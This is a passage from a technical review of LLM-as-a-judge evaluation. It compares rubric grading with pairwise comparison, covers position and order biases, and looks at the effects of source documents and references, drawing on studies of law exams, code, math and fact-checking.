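Student exams avoid this problem because the students produce the differences themselves. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) tested how closely GPT-5's grades match those of law professors. They used 205 student scripts from final exams in four subjects at leading US law schools.

According to Nagl, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a simple prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric. Grading each element of the rubric separately did no better, nor did pairwise comparison with the rubric.

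This comparison is cleaner than the one in JudgmentBench because GPT-5 had the rubric in both formats. The rubric helped GPT-5, but adding a second response did not.

The choice of standard may explain some of the contrast. Cope and colleagues judged AI grades against the professor's own, and a professor's rubric naturally helps a judge imitate that professor. Eric Posner, one of the professors behind the study, argues in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that every exam has a range of reasonable grades, and that a detailed rubric brings the AI closer to one professor's approach but leaves less room for creative or unexpected answers. JudgmentBench's standard instead favours holistic comparison, because its levels describe the overall quality that such a comparison is meant to capture.

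High correlation is also weak evidence that individual grades are correct. Nagl points out that the correlation can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high, which wouldn't affect a ranking but could turn a fail into a pass. In the review's worse example, from a Polish procurement exam, a judge that had the official criteria gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to work that the examiners had failed.

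Results from German law exams suggest that the benefit of a rubric depends on the judge. *GradeLegal* (2026) measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large disagreements count more. Adding a sample solution and a grading scheme raised GPT-5's agreement from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law, though the public-law result is based on only 16 scripts. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, according to Nagl. None of these conditions used pairwise comparison.

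### Judging code

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, argued against pairwise comparison for software tasks. They collected 450 responses to three kinds of task, which were translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description and summarising code. Two programmers scored each response from 1 to 5, and AI judges scored the responses one at a time or compared them in pairs. For each task, the main judges received the same two named aspects in both formats, such as readability and consistency with the source code.

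The table shows the results for GPT-4o. A random guess would be right in 33% of the pairs, because ties were possible.

| Task | Single scores, correlation with human scores | Pairwise verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.79 | 57% |
| Writing code | 0.57 | 49% |
| Summarising code | 0.23 | 25% |

Wang and colleagues recommend single scoring, but they measured the two methods differently, reporting a correlation of 0.79 for single scoring and an accuracy of 57% for pairwise comparison. These figures aren't comparable, because a correlation of 0.79 might go with a pairwise accuracy above or below 57%. The researchers could have converted the judge's single scores into pairwise verdicts and calculated accuracy the same way for both methods. The standard also favours single scoring, because the "right" verdict for each pair came from the programmers' separate scores,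 with a difference of less than half a point counting as a tie.

Their other argument is that pairwise verdicts were extremely inconsistent, but the published figures contradict each other. One version of the judge, which averaged 20 runs of GPT-4o, reportedly gave the same verdict in both orders for only 17% of code translation pairs. The resulting 83% flip rate would cap accuracy at about 59%, but the reported accuracy is 65%.

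The agreement figure may be low because the study counted identical labels, such as "first" in both orders, as agreement. A consistent judge should change its label when the responses swap places, so a low figure could be a good sign. Either way, these numbers are poor evidence that pairwise comparison is unreliable for code. The weak results on summaries are more convincing evidence of unreliability, and they apply to both formats.

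A judge can agree with people about a score and still miss an error, as one example from the study shows. A model had to translate a C program that generates pseudo-random numbers from 0 to 999,999. Its Python version didn't follow the original method and also allowed the number 1,000,000. GPT-4o gave it 3 out of 5, close to the programmers' average of 3.25. It explained the first problem well but missed the second.

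### Can pairwise comparison rank models by accuracy?

When questions have known answers, researchers can test a judge without relying on an expert's opinion or a prompted quality level. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, used five benchmarks with known answers, covering science, mathematics, reasoning and general facts. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each by the share of questions answered correctly. Then they showed a judge pairs of responses without the correct answers and asked which response it was more confident was correct. They used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the judge's choices into a second ranking.

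The two rankings were very similar on four of the five benchmarks. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rank correlations were above 0.9, and only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of obscure factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of them. As a judge, it still put 80% of model pairs in the right order when it compared responses pairwise, but only 62% when it labelled each response as correct or incorrect without a rubric. With o3, which could answer 59% of the questions, judging responses one at a time worked slightly better. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the two methods were about equally good for each of the three main judges.

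This suggests that the style biases of pairwise judges do limited damage to model rankings, but it is much weaker evidence that the judges found the errors. In about 58% of the pairs, both responses were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose based on correctness. When Remeli and Hardt rebuilt the ranking from these pairs alone, 84% of model pairs were still in the right order.

The judges must have been using something else that goes along with accuracy, and part of it was repetition. Weaker models often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves. To test whether this affected the verdicts of one judge, o3, Remeli and Hardt added repetition to one response in a pair. When both responses were right or both were wrong, adding it to the first response cut that response's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one response was right, the effect nearly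 disappeared, which suggests that o3 did rely on correctness when it could.

However, a judge can rank models correctly without much of that ability. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%, with independent mistakes. Suppose also that when exactly one response is right, a poor judge picks it only 60% of the time, and that the judge guesses when both are right or both are wrong.

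| Case | Share of questions | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 32% | 60% |
| Only B is right | 12% | 40% |
| Both are right | 48% | 50% |
| Both are wrong | 8% | 50% |

Overall, A wins 52% of the comparisons. With 5,000 questions, this small lead is enough to put A first more than 99% of the time. That ranking is correct even though the judge picks the wrong response in 40% of the comparisons between a right and a wrong one, and always picks a wrong response when both models are wrong.

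## How a rubric catches or misses an error

Unlike a ranking of models, a rubric score can in principle show whether a particular response is sound. But an error has to pass three steps before it affects that score in a useful way:

1. A criterion covers the error.
2. The judge applies that criterion correctly.
3. The total falls far enough to change the decision about the response.

Suppose a rubric covers half the errors in a set of responses, and the judge recognises 90% of those. Then 45% of all the errors lower a score. A judge that recognised 95% would raise this only to 47.5%, while a rubric that covered three quarters of the errors would raise it to 67.5% with the original judge. Even with that rubric, the errors the judge recognises may lower scores too little to matter.

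### What a grave error costs

Suppose a rubric has twenty criteria worth five points each. Response A meets all twenty but also contains a serious false claim, such as a medicine dose ten times too high. Response B contains no false claims but fails two of the criteria because it leaves out the required content.

| | No criterion covers the claim | Five-point deduction | A fatal error fails the response |
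|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, one grave false claim | 100 | 95 | Fail |
| B: sound, omits two points | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With the five-point deduction, the judge finds the false claim, but A still wins. The weights are at fault, because A loses only five points for a dangerous dose while B loses ten for two omissions. A deduction of more than ten points would put B ahead, but A would still beat a sound response with a few more omissions.

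A small deduction can also disappear in the judge's other mistakes. If the judge gets each of the twenty criteria wrong 5% of the time, independently, the standard deviation of the total is

$$5\sqrt{20\times 0.05\times 0.95}\approx 4.9\text{ points}$$

which is about as large as the deduction itself.

Under a rule that a fatal error fails the response, no amount of good content can make up for the false claim. The cost is that false alarms become much more serious. Suppose the rubric lists five fatal errors, and the judge wrongly reports each of them in 5% of sound responses. If these mistakes are independent, the rule fails 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of sound responses. With five-point deductions, the same mistakes would cost a sound response 1.25 points on average. (Ordinary deductions can mislead too, as in JudgmentBench, where they left the responses meant to be excellent with the lowest totals.)

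### The Polish procurement exam

Nagl recommends defining fatal errors in advance and uses the Polish exam mentioned earlier to show why this matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a set of facts, and the official committee graded the results. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments with a twelve-point answer key and eight criteria taken from the committee's documents.

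| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

A pass requires 50 points and no "cardinal" errors. The committee gave all three judgments fewer than 50 points and found cardinal errors in each. GPT-4o gave all three far more than 50 points and hardly distinguished Bielik's judgment from the other two.

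The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points. The committee gave every judgment 0, and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. A missing criterion can't explain this, because the rubric's criteria included whether the judgment selected, interpreted and applied the law correctly. The key also included the decisive provision, Article 107(2), under which the buyer should have asked the bidder for missing documents.

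Bielik had cited Article 107(3) instead. GPT-4o flagged this as a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points, while the committee found that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue. GPT-4o wrote that Claude's provisions were "correctly referenced", but the committee found that some of the cited articles didn't exist. GPT-4o had the key but not the text of the statute, so it may have had no way to check.

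A general rule about fatal errors therefore probably would not have changed the result, because GPT-4o considered the error minor and would have had to call it fatal. A rule that named the error, such as "denies that the buyer had to request the missing documents", would leave less to the judge's own view of how serious the error is. Nagl notes that nobody has tested such a rule on these judgments.

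The study is also very small, with three judgments and one judge that is now old. The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher. Its members said the gap in quality was too wide for this to matter, and the judgments cited articles that don't exist, which prejudice can't explain.

### Whether a criterion covers the error

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on coverage. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse response is longer or better formatted. For each task, annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria without seeing the responses. Judges then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human-written one. The table shows the accuracy of four of the seven judges.

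| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges did better with their own rubric than with none, and switching to the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. The judge was the same in each row, so the difference comes from the criteria.

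Zhang and colleagues also found that five methods of generating rubrics with models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and that more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human criterion. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but rose from 75% with two human criteria to 85% with eight.

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still prefer the worse response if the rubric is missing a key criterion. In one task, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to say that the rate is missing and ask for it. The criteria in the model's rubric cover the arithmetic instead, so a response that assumes a rate of 3% passes, and one that asks for the rate fails because it contains no result.

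The gap in accuracy between model-written and human rubrics was widest on safety tasks, where a good response often has to refuse. With one rubric-writing method, Gemini 3 Flash judged 25% of these pairs correctly using its own rubric and 91% using the human one.

These figures probably make human rubrics look somewhat better than they are. People supplied both the criteria and the preferences, so both may reflect the same view of what matters, and some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable. The judges also chose between two responses, so the results don't measure the share of errors they caught. Still, a gap of more than 20 points is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

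The results also qualify the usual advice to prefer task-specific criteria to generic ones. Generic criteria alone can do very badly. Nagl cites a legal study in which a judge's scores for general correctness correlated with experts' scores at only 0.02 to 0.08, and in FOCUS a generic rubric made judges miss slightly more planted errors in answers. But another judge in the review scored German case solutions on ten general criteria, with a reference solution that supplied the task-specific content, and its scores correlated with the average of three human graders at 0.76. The models in RubricBench wrote a new rubric for every task and still left out about half of what the annotators considered essential. A criterion helps if it names what might be wrong with the response, which even a task-specific criterion may not do.

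False claims are especially hard to cover in advance. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good response should state, but not everything that a bad one might get wrong. For the response about ice, the criterion "Says that water is densest at about 4 °C" would catch the mistake but no others. A broader criterion, such as "Gets a fact about water or ice wrong", would cover every factual mistake on the topic, but the judge would have to find the mistake without help from the rubric.

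### Whether the judge applies the criterion correctly

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) isolates this step with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items contains one AI output, one yes/no criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400.

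Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, with 89.4%. The human annotators, measured against the final agreed labels, averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records, so the best judges are about as good as a trained person at this narrow task. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than guessing.

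Peng and colleagues read the strongest judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, which lets an error through. At other times it added requirements that weren't in the criterion, which produces false alarms.

In one case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When a user asked it to paste a key, it refused but explained that a strict rule against exposing secrets applied. The rubric's criterion was whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly answered yes because the assistant had protected the key. It had graded whether the assistant refused well instead of whether it disclosed its instructions.

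Whether a judge is too strict or too permissive depends on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on the coding records and permissive on the reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. These two judges and Gemini 3.1 Pro made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records. Criteria that are impossible to judge therefore can't explain most of the mistakes.

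RuVerBench may make criteria look easier to apply than they are, because Peng and colleagues removed those that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. A broad criterion about factual errors often requires outside knowledge. Rao and Callison-Burch included one such criterion in CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the reference labels on 87% of them. The published kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.64. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 64% agreement, which makes the 87% less impressive than it sounds.

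The same judge also had trouble applying narrow criteria to students' answers to college chemistry questions, even though the answers averaged only 120 words. It agreed with the human graders on 78% of 819 yes/no decisions, and on 81% when the prompt included five graded examples. Some of the disagreements may be due to mistakes by the graders rather than the judge.

Telling the judge to be strict is not a dependable remedy. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that demanded explicit and complete satisfaction of the criterion. On coding, it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. (They ran these trials on a fifth of the benchmark, with only about 170 coding items, so some of each change may be chance.)

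Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge helped more consistently, especially on coding, but three to five votes gave most of the benefit. Repetition corrects only the mistakes that vary from run to run. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. Voting can change very few of such a judge's verdicts, even if many are wrong.

A judge may mark a criterion correctly but disregard that verdict in its final decision. In one RubricBench task, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that response B failed this requirement, then chose B anyway because it explained the problem better. A program that adds up the verdicts and enforces the mandatory criteria would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with an error that the judge had excused while marking the criterion.

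### Yes/no criteria and scales

In CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people more often on a yes/no criterion than on scales. It matched 87% of the yes/no labels for factual accuracy, but only 38–58% of the labels on four scales for qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness. Its scale ratings were within one level of the human labels 85–93% of the time, and it tended to be too generous overall. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against generalizing from this result, because the set has only one yes/no criterion and the scales measure different things.

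*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) kept the subject constant. Qwen 2.5 72B graded students' short science answers with two, three or five possible labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Some decline is inevitable because more labels create more ways to be wrong, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The five labels included "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they were categories rather than levels of quality, and the result is only indirect evidence about scales.

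Coarser labels raise agreement, but Nagl points out that they also discard information. A yes/no criterion such as "explains why ice floats" gives a nearly complete explanation the same score as either a blank page or a perfect answer. A scale whose scores usually agree to within one level may work better for ranking responses by overall quality.

Often, an error should lower the score by only one level. If a wrong temperature should turn a 5 into a 4, a judge that is often one level off can't reliably show it. A judge scoring on a scale can also notice the mistake and leave the score unchanged, as sometimes happened in FBI. A separate yes/no criterion for factual mistakes at least makes the judge decide whether there is one.

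### One prompt or one call per criterion

A judge can mark all the criteria in a single call or each one in a separate call. Autorubric uses separate calls so that a good impression on one criterion doesn't influence the next.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested whether this kind of structure makes grading more accurate. They compared five methods of rubric grading on four datasets with expert grades. One method put the whole rubric in a single prompt, and another scored each item yes or no and added up the results. They used the second method on two of the datasets, one with 48 answers to biology questions, with 1 to 22 rubric items each, and the other with 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score as a percentage of the scale,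 so lower is better.

| Judge | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, one call per item | DNA orders, whole rubric | DNA orders, one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

On the biology answers, separate calls helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA orders, all five judges did worse with separate calls.

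Two other methods had a model revise the rubric, and they show the risk of adding structure automatically. In one, o4-mini split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. On HarmBench, which asks whether a response complies with a harmful request, this raised GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts from 9.8% to 23.5%. In the other, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and the distance rose to 43.6%. On school essays, neither revision made much difference to GPT-4.1. (The fifth method, automatic prompt optimisation, was usually no better than the plain rubric and often much worse.)

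Dev and colleagues recommend putting the whole rubric in one prompt by default. That is reasonable advice for matching an expert's total score, but a matching total is weak evidence that a judge caught individual errors, since a missed error and a false alarm can cancel out. Splitting the rubric also changed the criteria, so the poor result may be due to the criteria o4-mini wrote rather than the splitting. All five judges were older models without extended reasoning.

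Peng and colleagues measured each verdict separately, with newer judges, and found a clearer loss of accuracy from combining criteria. Grading several criteria in one call made little difference on the research reports. On the coding records, every judge tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. They suggest that this happens because the judge has to find evidence for several decisions in the same long record.

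Length can't be the whole explanation, because the single prompt did better on the DNA orders, whose records also run to tens of thousands of tokens. But the two studies measured different things, and the DNA test covered only six distinct tasks. Peng and colleagues' measure is more relevant to someone who needs to know whether a particular error is present, so a separate call for each critical criterion seems worth the money when the material is long. The less important criteria can share a call.

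### The order of the score options

When a rubric describes five score levels, the judge has to pick one from a list, as in a multiple-choice test. Rubric grading can therefore have its own order bias, in which the order of the levels affects the score.

In the tests for *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, six open models scored the same texts ten times, with the rubric's levels in a different order each time. Each level appeared twice in each position, so a judge that relied only on the levels' descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts.

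| Judge, scoring news summaries | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma picked the last option 11.4 percentage points too often, so the order must have affected at least 11% of its scores. All the judges had the same prompts, so the direction of the bias comes from the model, not the layout. The experiment doesn't explain why one model favours the start of a list and another the end.

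This bias can hide errors. When the scores are listed from 1 to 5, a judge that favors later options, like Gemma 3 27B, will tend to be too lenient because the top score comes last. If the order is reversed, it will tend to be too harsh, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate should both rise. Switching to yes/no options doesn't remove the problem. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

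Shuffling the options several times and averaging the scores evens out the bias. Random orders worked about as well as the carefully balanced set. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Autorubric's default of one random order per response takes less compute, but the bias then averages out only over many responses, as it does when pairs are shown in a random order.

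Balancing the order made scores fairer but not always more accurate. Scores from ten balanced orders agreed with human ratings better than scores from ten repetitions of the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for judges with a strong bias. The correlation rose by about 0.08 with GPT-OSS-20B but by only about 0.02 with GPT-OSS-120B. Shuffling can't add a missing criterion to the rubric or help a judge notice a false claim.

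When several responses to a prompt were scored, changing the order of the options still changed which one scored highest on 15–41% of prompts. The order of the criteria also shifted the scores when a judge marked several criteria in one call, which is another reason to mark each critical criterion in its own call.

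## What the judge is shown and which model judges

A judge can miss an error even when the rubric contains the right criterion, because it may not have the information to check that criterion. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. But one of the passages gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot, and when the judge saw the passages too, it flagged the answer.

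No judge could have found this error from the answer alone, because the same answer would have been correct if the passages hadn't mentioned a price.

### Judging with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on seven public datasets by changing only what the judge saw. The judges assessed each response on its own.

The clearest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. On 1,100 of these claims, three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) had a balanced accuracy of 0.565–0.587 when they saw only the claim and 0.775–0.795 when they also saw the document. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but all three judges were much more accurate with the document than any of them was without it.

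Some of this gap follows from the labels. Whether a document supports a claim is a question about the document, so a judge that hasn't seen it can only guess from how plausible the claim sounds. The more informative finding is how little the choice of judge mattered, about two points in either condition. (Three judges are too few to show that this holds generally.)

On news summaries, showing the judge the source article helped mainly by preventing it from flagging accurate sentences as errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 632 summary sentences from FRANK, a dataset in which people labelled each sentence as accurate or not.

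| Shown with the summary | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, Gemini flagged most sentences as wrong, whether or not they were. With the article, it missed a few more errors but raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

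False alarms do damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment, two open models revised their own responses after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of instructions they followed fell from 84% to 70%, whereas just telling them to revise raised it to 87%. Of the 331 instructions that the revisions broke, the judge had wrongly objected to 185.

A source doesn't always help this much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Giving the judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. On RAGTruth, the dataset with the second-floor question, Gemini raised 12.4 false alarms per sound answer without a source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with the source for a different answer. It also found more of the real errors with the wrong source (76%) than with none (61%), presumably because it flagged so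 much more of the text.

When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source in total, it kept 98% of its hit rate and raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, with almost no loss of hits.

On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues separated the effects of showing the judge the source and stating the requirements an answer had to meet. Showing the source accounted for the entire 32-point gain in hit rate, while stating the requirements did the most to reduce false alarms. This suggests that a judge uses rubric criteria mainly to decide what counts as an error, and needs the source to find one.

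That analysis came after the fact, though. The prediction they had written down also covered a fourth factor, the type of judge, and it failed. This was common in the study, which derived its predictions from cybernetics, the theory of how systems regulate themselves. Kumar and colleagues committed to 83 testable statements in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the bar they had set, 50 went in the predicted direction and 18 went the opposite way. Most of the failures were predictions of how large an effect would be or which answers it would affect. The basic contrast between judging with and without the source held up, so the failures count against the theory more than against the practical advice. (The predictions were in a private repository, so readers can't check when they were written.)

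### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer can lead a judge to report false errors even when the reference is correct. On FRANK, adding a reference summary to the article more than doubled the false alarms, and a judge given only the reference did no better than one given neither. This is probably because an article has many acceptable summaries. If a summary includes a detail that the reference leaves out, the judge may call it unsupported even though the article confirms it.

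On HaluEval, a set of questions with one correct answer each, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 when it saw the reference answer, 0.852 when it saw the background facts and 0.645 when it saw neither. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer simply repeats it. But the judge also caught slightly more false answers with the reference (88%) than with the facts (85%).

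Even for factual questions, a reference may leave out correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's references but correct according to human annotators. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29–0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65–0.78. Across 624 answers, judging by the references alone was too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

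A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead, even with prompts meant to prevent this. This helps when the reference is wrong but does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

Without a reference answer, a judge may compare the response with an answer of its own. On HaluEval, Gemini wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led Gemini to think of its own answer and reject anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording. If so, a judge's accuracy should depend heavily on its own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) did find that judges assessed other models' answers more accurately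 on questions they could answer correctly themselves.

### What a second response adds

In pairwise comparison, the second response can partly serve as a reference, because a conflict between the two responses, such as 14 °C against 4 °C in the ice example, shows the judge where to look for an error. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* describes this as grounding each response in the other.

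A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose two models each get the temperature wrong 20% of the time, independently, and give the same figure half the time when both are wrong. If their figures differ, each response has a 53% chance of being wrong. If their figures match, the chance is only 3%. The second response could therefore help even a judge with no information about water estimate whether an answer is wrong, though not which of two conflicting figures to believe.

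Now suppose the models learned from similar data. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, but in 15% of cases both give the same wrong figure. A response that matches the other is now wrong 17% of the time, only slightly less than the 20% the judge would have assumed without seeing the other response, so the match is almost no evidence that the figure is correct.

It is unclear how much of pairwise comparison's advantage comes from this extra information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both ways, and its effective accuracy rose from 60.5% with single scores to 80.6% with pairwise comparison. Ties also fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, so much of the gain may come from finer distinctions rather than new information. The Korean test by Son and colleagues is better evidence that the extra information helps, because its judges named the planted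 error about three times as often when they could see both versions.

A wrong second response can also mislead the judge. In the bookshop example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong total when judging a pair of responses, even though it could work out the right one on its own. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest is Kumar and colleagues' test with the wrong source, which suggests that a judge shown misleading text will also find fault with sound answers.

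### How capable the judge has to be

If a judge has everything it needs to check a response, a cheap model might do as well as an expensive one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted a rubric for each question, including the official answer if there was one. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then wrote answers at three levels of reasoning effort and graded all the answers at the same three levels.

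When Luna reasoned more, its answers earned 0.93 of full marks, up from 0.79. More reasoning by the judges changed the marks they gave by at most 0.006. The more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same marks as the cheaper ones.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions. When the judges had the official answer but not the criteria, their agreement stayed at 0.89, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell to 0.63, the marks rose by 7% of full marks, and reasoning effort began to matter. So the judges needed the official answer more than the criteria. The exceptions were a mathematics question and a civics question, which the judges could apparently answer themselves.

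No human marked these answers, so the study shows that the judges agreed with one another but not whether they were right. Lin did test the judges on blank sheets, which always got zero, and on the official answers, which averaged 0.99, but grading these is much easier than finding one wrong step in a good answer.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human experts and got a much worse result. It collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. The judges graded these answers and 224 AI-written solutions to the same problems, using a reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to each step.

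| Judge | Students: same score as expert | Students: off by 2 or more points | AI-written: same score as expert | AI-written: off by 2 or more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% | 58% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% | 68% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% | 52% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% | 37% | 43% |

The rubric wasn't the problem. A second person graded 50 of the student answers, gave the same score as the first grader on 82% of them, and was never off by two points.

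Many of the judges' mistakes came from missing or excusing errors. Of 64 student answers that Gemini misgraded by at least two points, it misjudged the severity of an error in 26, often by giving partial credit after a wrong calculation when the rubric didn't allow it. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual notation. Telling Gemini to verify its work first raised the share of large mistakes from 29% to 35%.

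Mao and colleagues think students' mistakes are harder to judge because they are less predictable to language models. Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the reason, since 89% of 72 badly graded answers were still badly graded after a model rewrote them in a standard format. However, the judges read transcriptions of handwritten work, and any transcription errors the checks missed would have affected only the student answers. The AI-written solutions may also have been easier to grade if more of them were completely right or completely wrong.

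Lin's result and this one conflict less than they seem to, because Lin measured agreement among judges, while Mao and colleagues measured agreement with experts. Lin's answers were also written by AI models and were mostly good, so there were fewer mistakes to find. Judges also used the answer key differently in the two tasks. A judge can often check a short exam answer by matching it against the key, but a student's proof may take a different route from the reference solution, and the judge then has to follow the reasoning. A strong judge is more likely to be worth its price for proofs, although GPT-5.2's poor results show that general ability doesn't guarantee good grading.

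The RuVerBench results of Peng and colleagues fit this explanation. On research reports, 17 of the 18 judges were within about 9 points of each other in balanced accuracy. On coding records, which are seven times as long and full of failed attempts and repairs, the same 17 differed by up to almost 19 points. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 88% on the reports and 72% on the coding records. A small judge may therefore be good enough when the evidence for a criterion is easy to find.

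Reasoning can make pairwise comparison much more accurate, at least for small judges without an answer key. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), turning on reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on pairs of responses to reasoning tasks from 77% to 96%. Adding a rubric instead raised it only to 79%. On safety tasks the rubric helped more, with 95% accuracy against 88% for reasoning, probably because the right choice depends on a policy that the rubric spells out. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the hardest chat pairs with either reasoning or a rubric.

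### Whether different judges miss the same errors

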